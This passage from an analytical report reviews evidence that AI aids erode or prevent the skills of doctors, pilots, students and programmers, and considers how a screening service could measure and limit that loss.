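Unaided detection fell in all four clinics, by 6 percentage points overall (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers before the aid arrived and eight in colonoscopies done without it afterwards, too few to show whether patients came to harm.

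### Other explanations for the fall

A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors. Nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas, so a fall in the rate could mean that the doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had them.

The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remained after the adjustment.

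Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in the middle of the study, on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. This objection is weaker than it looks, because many of the extra colonoscopies may have replaced screening ones that the study did not count. It seems at least as likely that patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas.

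The results with the aid on fit that explanation quite well. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors without it would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients (25.3 / 1.2), close to the 22.4% they found on the other days. So both of the later figures could be due to a group of patients with fewer adenomas, or to doctors who had become less careful on all days, with the aid making up part of the loss. Detection rates from similar clinics that never had the aid would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study had no such clinics.

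A few doctors also had a large influence on the result. Detection by the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. The five women did about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detection. There is no obvious reason why an aid would affect female doctors so much more, so the difference may reflect which patients they saw, or an unusually high detection rate in the first period.

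The researchers mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It could explain why the clinics with the highest initial rates fell furthest. It doesn't easily explain why the average fell, since some clinics should also have had an unusually bad first period and then improved.

Even if the aid did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. Osmani asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could really lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had just changed their habits. The second possibility has some experimental support. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which detection fell when people *expected* AI support, and an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less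 during colonoscopy with an aid.

The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. This is the most useful missing figure, because if withdrawal time had become shorter on days without the aid, reduced effort would be the likely explanation. In a reply to letters about the study (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*), they reasonably describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

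### Later studies

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for a loss of skill and did not find one.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital installed an aid in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched similar patients, leaving 2,356 with the aid and 2,356 without. Unaided detection did not decline over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the aid arrived had "accelerated learning curves" even in unaided colonoscopies, while the others showed no significant change.

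Those learning curves need some care. The researchers used a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results lie above or below a target. A doctor who stays steadily above the target can get a rising curve without improving. The result is therefore better evidence that good doctors kept their skill than that the aid taught them anything. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but points out that they come from a single hospital and that developers of the aid were among the researchers. (The editorial also says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors. In fact, all of the Polish doctors were experienced.)

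More worryingly, Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without the aid but only 0.7% with it. The doctors also found more large adenomas without the aid. Henry and East suggest that it may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. An aid mainly helps with small, subtle growths, so it should make little difference to whether a doctor sees a cancer that size. Okumura therefore thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

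This explanation seems more plausible than the distraction theory, but it weakens the original study. If the matching missed something that affected cancer rates, it may also have missed something that affected adenoma rates. The figures in the reply are also hard to reconcile. The reply gives 31 cancers without the aid and 16 with it, but 31 out of 2,356 patients is 1.3%, not 1.8%. Even the smaller difference would be somewhat surprising if it were due to chance.

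Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI aid, while they used one, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the aid and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did better afterwards than before, and three did worse. The less experienced doctors showed no significant lasting change either.

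Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, and the researchers suggest the results may differ because the Polish doctors still used the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. A loss that disappears after the aid is withdrawn would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

The Norwegian trial doesn't prove this, however. Its 95% interval allows a detection rate of about 23% to 31% after the aid was removed, so the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen by as much as 5 percentage points. They averaged about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, enough to hide a dip in the first few weeks. The aid also hadn't improved their results while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

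Taken together, the colonoscopy studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely, at least over a year or so. They don't rule out that doctors who use an aid on some days take less care on the days they work without it.

### Pilots and accountants

Older kinds of automation provide evidence over longer periods. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots who normally flew with a lot of automation. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots were still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

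These pilots' mental skills were weaker than their manual ones, although Bainbridge had emphasised the decline of manual skills. In 1976, Prophet published research on breaks from flying that found the same pattern. Pilots retained well-learned movements, but their ability to remember procedures, do calculations and keep track of position got significantly worse within a few months. So a few months can be long enough to lose some skills, but the pilots in Prophet's research had stopped flying, while the Polish doctors were still doing colonoscopies without the aid.

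Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Finding an adenoma on a screen is mostly visual search, which is perhaps closer to scanning instruments than to working out where the aircraft is. This might be one reason the colonoscopy studies found so little lasting loss. The screening service's professionals also have to reason about cases, such as whether a recent infection explains a high blood marker. The pilots' results suggest that this kind of reasoning may be more vulnerable to loss, although 16 pilots are a small basis for a prediction about medicine. The service should test this reasoning separately from the ability to spot a shadow on a scan.

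### Does opacity make it worse?

None of these studies separates the effect of opacity from the effect of automation. The accountants' system did not use AI, so people can evidently lose skills without a neural network. A transparent points score might also weaken skills. A nurse may get worse at deciding which facts matter if she no longer has to do it because the score always lists the same four.

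There is still good reason to suspect that opacity adds to the problem. Professionals can learn from disagreeing with a transparent model, as Lim and colleagues argue, but much less from disagreeing with an opaque one. So opacity probably has little effect on how much people practise and more effect on what they learn while using the aid.

The effect may also be larger when users can't check the output. Doctors can check a spot that a colonoscopy aid marks, but not a five-year prognosis, so results from colonoscopy may understate the effect of an opaque aid that makes prognoses.

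An experiment could test whether an aid's opacity contributes to skill loss by giving one group of professionals an opaque aid and another a transparent model of equal accuracy, then testing both groups unaided a year later. A third group with neither would show how much of any loss came from automation in general.

### How the service can measure it

The screening service can't reliably detect a loss of skill from the occasional cases that professionals judge without the aid. If they judge one case in ten unaided, only 50 of those people a year will have the condition, so the estimate of unaided sensitivity will have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A fall from 80% to 72% could easily go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the service needs unaided judgements of about 440 people with the condition before launch and another 440 afterwards.

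Past cases are a better source. Before launch, twenty professionals could each judge 22 people with the condition, mixed with many healthy ones. A year later they would judge a second set, which has to be new to them but equally difficult. Each round gives 440 judgements of people with the condition, though these provide less information if everyone judges the same small set of cases than if all 440 cases are different. The service should record time per case as well as accuracy, and compare that time with time per case in routine unaided work.

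The service also needs a comparison group, which the Polish study lacked. If it has several clinics, it can introduce the aid first in a randomly chosen half and test the professionals in both groups. A fall in skill that also appears in the clinics without the aid must have another cause.

After launch, the service should not measure the aid's benefit by comparing aided with unaided cases. In Poland, detection with the aid in the second period was 2.9 points higher than detection without it, but 3.1 points lower than in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials overstated the benefit of these aids because doctors in the trials had become worse without them. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had also used an aid.

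*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing whole hospitals, using 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that randomly received an aid early, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 others. The 54.9% covers every colonoscopy in the study at those 42 facilities, whether or not the doctor switched the aid on, so any loss in unaided work was smaller than the gain from aided work. The researchers didn't know which colonoscopies used the aid, so they couldn't tell whether there was a loss.

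### How much availability makes up for lost skill?

Suppose the service does find a loss. Whether it misses more people overall depends on how often the aid is available. Let U be the professionals' unaided sensitivity before launch, U′ their unaided sensitivity afterwards, A their sensitivity with the aid, and s the share of cases in which they have it. Overall sensitivity after launch is

sA + (1 − s)U′

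This is at least as high as before if

s ≥ (U − U′) / (A − U′)

If unaided sensitivity falls from 80% to 72% and aided sensitivity is 90%, the aid has to be available in at least 8/18, or about 44%, of cases. With the sceptical professional from the earlier example, aided sensitivity is only 81.5%, and the figure rises to 8/9.5, or about 84%. The table gives the break-even share for other losses:

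| Unaided sensitivity falls from 80% to | Aided sensitivity 90% | Aided sensitivity 81.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 17% | 57% |
| 76% | 29% | 73% |
| 72% | 44% | 84% |
| 64% | 62% | 91% |

An aid that adds little has to be available almost all the time to make up for even a moderate loss.

The formula also works with adenoma detection rates if the share of patients with adenomas stays the same, because that unknown share cancels out. For the Polish study it gives

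(28.4 − 22.4) / (25.3 − 22.4) = 6.0 / 2.9 ≈ 2.1

To make up for the loss, the aid would have to be available in about 210% of cases, which is impossible. Even if the doctors had used it every time, they would have found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% before it was introduced. But these are point estimates, and the difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, there may have been no loss to make up for.

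In most services, the aid would be available for far more than the break-even share of cases. If it were available for 95% of the screening service's cases, with aided sensitivity of 90% and unaided sensitivity of 72%, the service would find about 445 of the 500 people with the condition, compared with 400 before. The lost skill would account for only two missed cases a year.

Some periods can be much worse than that average. If the service had to switch the aid off for a whole quarter, its professionals would see about 125 people with the condition and find 90 of them, instead of the 100 they would once have found. The calculation also assumes that the unaided cases are typical. If the service leaves its most unusual patients to professionals because the aid is unreliable for them, the loss of skill would affect the people who most need an expert, and they could be worse off than before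 even if the service does no worse overall.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

People often give up skills. Few accountants today can add long columns of figures in their heads as fast as their predecessors could, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them worse accountants. Losing a skill is acceptable if something dependable replaces it and people don't need the skill for anything else.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of the complications without open surgery.

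This is an encouraging example, but Chehade is writing with hindsight. A hospital that lets a skill go today in the hope that better technology will make it unnecessary puts patients at risk in the meantime, so the replacement should already work before the skill disappears. Losing the ability to operate also differs from losing the ability to judge. A surgeon who can't do open surgery can usually still see that a patient is bleeding, but a professional who can no longer judge a scan may not be able to see that the aid has made a mistake.

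Van de Sande, Buijsman and colleagues prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less time searching each frame of video for polyps may spend more time making sure that no part of the bowel stays hidden from the camera. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the aid is absent, working badly or misleading. Their point is fair, but a manager should check that the reallocation happens. If the service uses the time saved to give each professional more cases, the professionals lose practice in one skill without gaining practice in another.

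In an interview in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, Dominitz compares the aids to blind-spot sensors in cars. Drivers may come to depend on the sensors and have more accidents without them, but the sensors may also prevent accidents. If nearly every car has a working sensor, a small loss of skill hardly matters. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy colonoscopy aids for all its facilities, so its doctors are less likely to have to work without one. But a cyberattack or a faulty update could then disable the aids at many clinics at once.

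It would be fine for the screening service's nurses to forget how to add up the points score by hand, provided the computer does it correctly and they can look up the rules. Losing the ability to judge a case unaided would matter, however, if the professionals are supposed to catch the aid's mistakes. The service could reasonably let some of them lose that ability and have others check the aid, but it could then no longer count the first group as a safeguard.

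## Measuring whether people still learn

The professionals who check the aid today learned the job without it, but they will retire, and their replacements may use the aid from their first week. Good results with the aid are poor evidence that these beginners have learned the job, though a manager can easily conclude that they have.

### Why results with the aid say little about learning

In the test before launch, experienced professionals acted on 96% of the aid's correct flags and found 30% of the people it missed. Suppose a beginner acts on 99% of the correct flags but finds only 10% of the people it missed. The team formula gives:

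| | Team's sensitivity, aid at 90% | Team's sensitivity, aid at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional | 89.4% | 76.2% |
| Beginner | 90.1% | 72.3% |

In a normal year the beginner finds slightly more people with the condition than the experienced colleague does. Someone who knew nothing about the condition and agreed with all of the aid's outputs would find 90% of them. The difference in skill shows only when the aid gets worse or disappears.

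Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which lasts after a delay and carries over to new problems. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to AI. Learning is the change in what a person can do unaided:

learning = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is a person's unaided ability before a period of using AI, and K₁ is their unaided ability afterwards. Neither can be inferred from the work they produce during that period. Practice often teaches more when it feels hard because learners have to recall things and correct their own mistakes. An aid that makes practice easier could therefore improve performance while reducing learning.

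In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI system for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their aided results were too high.

Somebody also has to supervise the unaided test. In a pilot experiment with programmers that Shen and Tamkin (2026) report in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Fan also describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that after ChatGPT came out, students' results rose when they were unsupervised and fell when they were supervised.

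### Why never-skilling is hard to detect

Deskilling appears as a drop in a person's own scores, for example from 80% to 72%. Never-skilling produces no such drop, because a beginner who fails to acquire a skill never had a higher score.

Suppose the screening service employs 20 professionals who find 80% of cases unaided. Two retire each year, and the service replaces them with people who trained with the aid and never get beyond 65%. After five years the average is 72.5%, and after ten years it is 65%. Nobody's score has fallen, so a yearly retest that compares each person with their earlier result would not detect the decline.

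Comparing beginners who train with the aid and beginners who train without it would reveal the problem, but a single service has too few beginners. Because beginners differ in talent, having each one judge more cases doesn't remove the need to test more beginners. If their true sensitivities typically vary by about 8 points either side of the average, and each judges 50 people with the condition, the comparison needs about 16 beginners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. A service that takes on four beginners a year would need eight years to reach the total of 32. Several services could pool their results, as long as some of them still train people without an aid.

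Records of how people use AI don't solve this problem either, even though AI companies have millions of them. Fan points out that they show what people produce with AI rather than what they can do without it. They also come mostly from skilled workers, who developed their abilities earlier.

The cheapest precaution is for the service to test its current beginners before introducing the aid, at set points such as six months, one year and two years into the job. It can then give later beginners an equally difficult test at the same points. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because recruits and teaching may also change, but without the early scores there would be no baseline.

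### School pupils with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known randomised experiment, which split nearly 1,000 pupils into three groups. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for their practice problems, another used a version with safeguards that gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

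| | Practice score, compared with control | Later exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

These percentages are relative, so if the control group averaged 60 marks in the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used it as a "crutch". The guided tutor avoided this harm and more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that these pupils did no better in the exam than the control group.

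The exam came in the same session as the practice, so the trial can't show what happens over years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for up to 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent per assignment fell by 30%. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Entrance exam scores also fell, by 24% for high school and 18% for university, but the full loss took about two years to appear.

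This observational study compares the change in each pupil's scores after they began using AI with the change among pupils who never used it, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups. But if a pupil lost interest in school in the same month they started copying homework from a chatbot, the comparison would attribute the effect of both to AI. The estimated loss is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average exam scores, which is enough to move a typical pupil below about 92% of the others. Some of that loss probably has another cause. Still, the full loss appeared only after a delay, which is a good reason not to be reassured by a short trial that finds no harm.

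### Engineers who learned a new tool

To study learning at work, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

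The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Of the skills in the quiz, debugging is the closest to noticing when an aid's advice is wrong, so the people who used AI seem to have learned less of the skill they would most need to check its code.

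Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four people had it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the scores are only tentative evidence of how best to use the assistant.

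### What happens just after the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone, with the option to skip any problem.

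| Experiment | Solved after removal, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the control group. Removing many of the control group's weakest members made that group's results look better.

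This could explain most of the gap. If the 43 people had stayed and solved a quarter of the final problems, the control group's rate would have been about 61% instead of 74%, not far above the AI group's 57%.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without AI, and only those results determined who was excluded. The exclusion rates were similar, at 11.7% in the AI group and 12.9% in the control group. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 12, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. For fractions, 6 points is the figure to use. The reading experiment also had a pretest and found a larger gap of 13 points.

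In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. The researchers assigned people to have AI or not, but people chose how to use it, so this gap doesn't show that asking for answers lowered people's scores. People who ask for answers may be less interested in fractions to begin with.

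One result suggests that this happened. The people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had worked through the problems without it. Their lead probably comes from earlier differences in ability or motivation. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy fraction problems were too few to reveal every such difference.

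It is also unclear how much of this effect reflects learning. The participants were American adults who had already studied fractions, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so some may have stopped trying when the help was removed. The test came within minutes of the help ending, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. These experiments are good evidence that AI help can lower people's unaided results straight afterwards, but much weaker evidence that it prevents them from acquiring a skill.

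### People who did learn from AI

Another randomised experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT. In a supervised test immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The test had only five questions, so the initial gain is about a third of a question per student.

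The most likely reason for the difference from the Turkish trial is that the AI took over a different part of the work. Students with ChatGPT spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, and the test covered what they had read. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot solved the problems, which was the skill the exam tested. A screening aid is more like the Turkish chatbot because it makes the judgements that beginners are supposed to learn to make.

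Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers, and the number of problems they solved per hour rose by 15%, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled agents. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement, apparently because they had picked up the habits of better colleagues. These breakdowns let the researchers measure what agents could do without the aid, but they were unplanned, and the study covers only one firm.

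Games provide the longest record of whether people still learn. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, and within about a year players could study with programs stronger than any human. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one such program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

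Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had only memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves had improved too. So had moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Memorisation can't explain much of that improvement. Comparing play before and after 2016 can't rule out every other cause, but after such a long flat period it is hard to think of a better explanation than the programs.

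Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, taught chess players patterns found inside an opaque network. They searched the calculations of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and kept patterns that were missing from human games and that another AI system could learn. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each pattern. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new ones, and all four improved. The study had very few players, and practice may account for some of the gain, but it suggests that people can learn from a system even when nobody can follow how it works.

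### What the successful cases have in common

Feedback came quickly in all of these cases except the undergraduates'. An agent sees within a minute whether the customer is satisfied. A Go player can try a different move and see how the program's estimate of their chances changes. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than in medicine. The screening service, by contrast, may wait years to learn that someone it sent home had the condition.

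The aids also showed people more than a conclusion. A suggested reply is a complete example of what a good agent would write, and AlphaZero's moves show a plan, even if the reasons for it stay hidden. A screen that displays only "refer" gives a beginner nothing to imitate on the next case. So what the aid displays may matter more for learning than whether anyone understands the network.

Most importantly, people still did the work themselves. Go professionals study with programs but play their matches without them. They and the grandmasters were also experts before they saw a superhuman program, so their success is weak evidence about whether a beginner can learn the basics the same way.

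Fast feedback isn't enough by itself, as an experiment with more than 200 chess-club students shows. They all trained for 12 weeks on the same app, which gave automatic tips, according to *Research platform overview*, a page by the researcher Stefanos Poulidis. One group could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Knowledge at Wharton reports that their play improved by 30%, while the group that got only the automatic tips improved by 64%. The students knew that asking too often could harm their learning, yet INSEAD Knowledge reports that their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

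People don't always seek the most useful feedback. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a chess website. Players improved after they had a program analyse their failures and got worse after it analysed their successes, but they were far more likely to ask for analysis of their successes.

Fan thinks the best explanation of the mixed results is that learning depends on who does the thinking, but warns that this isn't established. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, but none of the experiments Fan reviewed randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did, which would be much harder to control.

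### Who will check the aid in ten years?

If beginners don't learn to judge cases unaided, a profession could eventually run out of people who can notice its aids' mistakes. Researchers have measured only part of this argument:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Less experienced people catch fewer of an aid's mistakes | Measured, in radiologists |
| Unrestricted AI help can reduce what people learn from a task | Measured, over periods from minutes to three months |
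| Beginners who use a screening aid for years will learn less | Inferred |
| The profession will then lack people who can check its aids | Inferred |

The evidence for the first claim is the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The step from the second claim to the third is the most doubtful, because professional training lasts years and includes lectures, supervision and exams, any of which might make up for less practice. But a trainee who uses an aid every day will miss far more practice than a programmer who uses one for half an hour.

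Lenharo quotes Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants, as saying that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience. He says the same about accounting and law. His prediction is informed, but nobody has yet tested a generation of professionals who trained with AI throughout.

There may also be fewer beginners to train. If an aid does the simple cases that juniors used to practise on, employers have less reason to hire them. Fan cites two studies that found falling junior recruitment at firms that adopted AI, and several economic models in which automating entry-level work removes the way people learn skills that can't be written down. Each employer can save money by hiring experts trained elsewhere, but if every employer does this, no one trains new experts.

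The fourth claim also assumes that people will still need to check the aids. If future systems become so reliable that human checks no longer prevent any harm, the lost skill won't matter much. AI is improving quickly enough to make this a serious possibility for some tasks. But the service would need good evidence that the checks were no longer needed before it let the skill disappear, and part of that evidence comes from people who can tell when the aid is wrong.

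Failing to train people to judge unaided is also a worse mistake than training them unnecessarily. Unnecessary training wastes some time, but if the service turns out to need experts it hasn't trained, training new ones may take five years or more, and most of the people who could have taught them will have retired.

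## Arranging the work so that people keep their judgement

A beginner who has learned to judge cases unaided will keep the skill only if the job still requires it. Whether it does depends first on the role the service gives the aid.

| Role of the aid | What the professional still does unaided | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an answer from the start | Possibly nothing | Over-reliance |
| Advises after the professional has answered | Judges every case | The professional defends the first answer |
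| Reads each case independently | Judges every case | Many disagreements to settle |
| Sorts cases | Judges the cases it passes on | Nobody looks at the others |
| Suggests tests or hypotheses | Interprets the results and decides | The right test is missing from the list |

The system usually recommends an answer from the start, which is the quickest arrangement. Inexperienced radiologists who worked this way followed many wrong suggestions about mammograms. Having people answer first keeps them in practice, but it saves no reading time, and saving time may be why the service wanted an aid.

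### Keeping the aid's output away from the decision

Buijsman proposes that organisations avoid aids whose output is the final decision, or very close to it. If the aid helps at an earlier stage, the professional can explain the decision without mentioning the aid, so it matters less that nobody can explain the aid. Buijsman thinks such arrangements avoid most problems of over-reliance and under-reliance, and let people challenge the reasons for a decision. Buijsman uses three cases to argue that this is practical: an aid for diagnosing sepsis, a second reader in breast screening, and a system that sorts insurance claims.

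The sepsis aid comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. They interviewed six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model, and five of them said they simply ignored its score, because it didn't help them decide what to do next. The researchers then built SepsisLab, which lists the five missing laboratory tests that would do most to reduce its uncertainty about a patient. To find them, the program fills in many plausible values for each missing result and checks how much its prediction varies. It asks for more tests when its uncertainty exceeds a set level, using the formula

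uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the patient will develop sepsis within four hours. The uncertainty is greatest when p is 50%, and falls to zero when p is 0 or 100%. On past patients whose laboratory results the researchers had hidden, restoring the 9.6% of results that the program asked for made its predictions nearly as good as restoring all of them.

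Alongside its list of tests, SepsisLab displays a risk score for now and for the next four hours, and colours each patient green, yellow or red. Buijsman describes it as giving no direct recommendation on whether the patient has sepsis, but the score and colours are very close to the final decision. This makes SepsisLab an imperfect example of the proposal, though a hospital could hide the score and keep the list of tests. There is also little evidence that it helps. Six clinicians tried a prototype and liked it, but nobody measured whether they made better diagnoses.

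An aid that suggested only tests could still lead a doctor astray. Suppose a doctor orders the five tests it lists, but a sixth, unlisted test would have revealed the disease. The doctor can explain the diagnosis from the five results, but it is still wrong. Buijsman acknowledges that the arrangement assumes clinicians can still tell which tests a patient needs. Doctors who rely on the aid would keep their skill at interpreting tests but might lose their skill at choosing them.

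Sivaraman and colleagues tried a wider range of prompts with 25 physicians, who thought aloud as they chose treatments for complicated sepsis cases. Some prompts pointed out unusual features of the case, and others showed what colleagues had done. Among other effects, the prompts led physicians to resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. The study shows that an aid can influence reasoning without recommending an answer, but it doesn't show that patients would do better.

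### An independent second reader

In the test before launch, the service's professionals, working unaided, referred 84% of the people whom the aid had flagged correctly and 44% of those it had missed. From these figures we can work out what would happen if both read all 10,000 cases without seeing each other's answers. The figures for healthy people assume that the two make unrelated mistakes:

| | With the condition | Healthy |
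|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 378 | 95 |
| Only the aid flags | 72 | 855 |
| Only the professional flags | 22 | 855 |
| Neither flags | 28 | 7,695 |

If the service referred everyone flagged by either the professional or the aid, it would find 472 people with the condition, compared with 450 for the aid alone and about 447 for professionals who see the aid's advice. But false alarms would almost double, from 950 to 1,805. Alternatively, a second professional could review the roughly 1,800 disagreements. To match the aid alone, this reviewer would have to keep 72 of the 94 people with the condition and dismiss half of the 1,710 healthy ones. That may be difficult, since the aid and the first professional disagreed on these cases.

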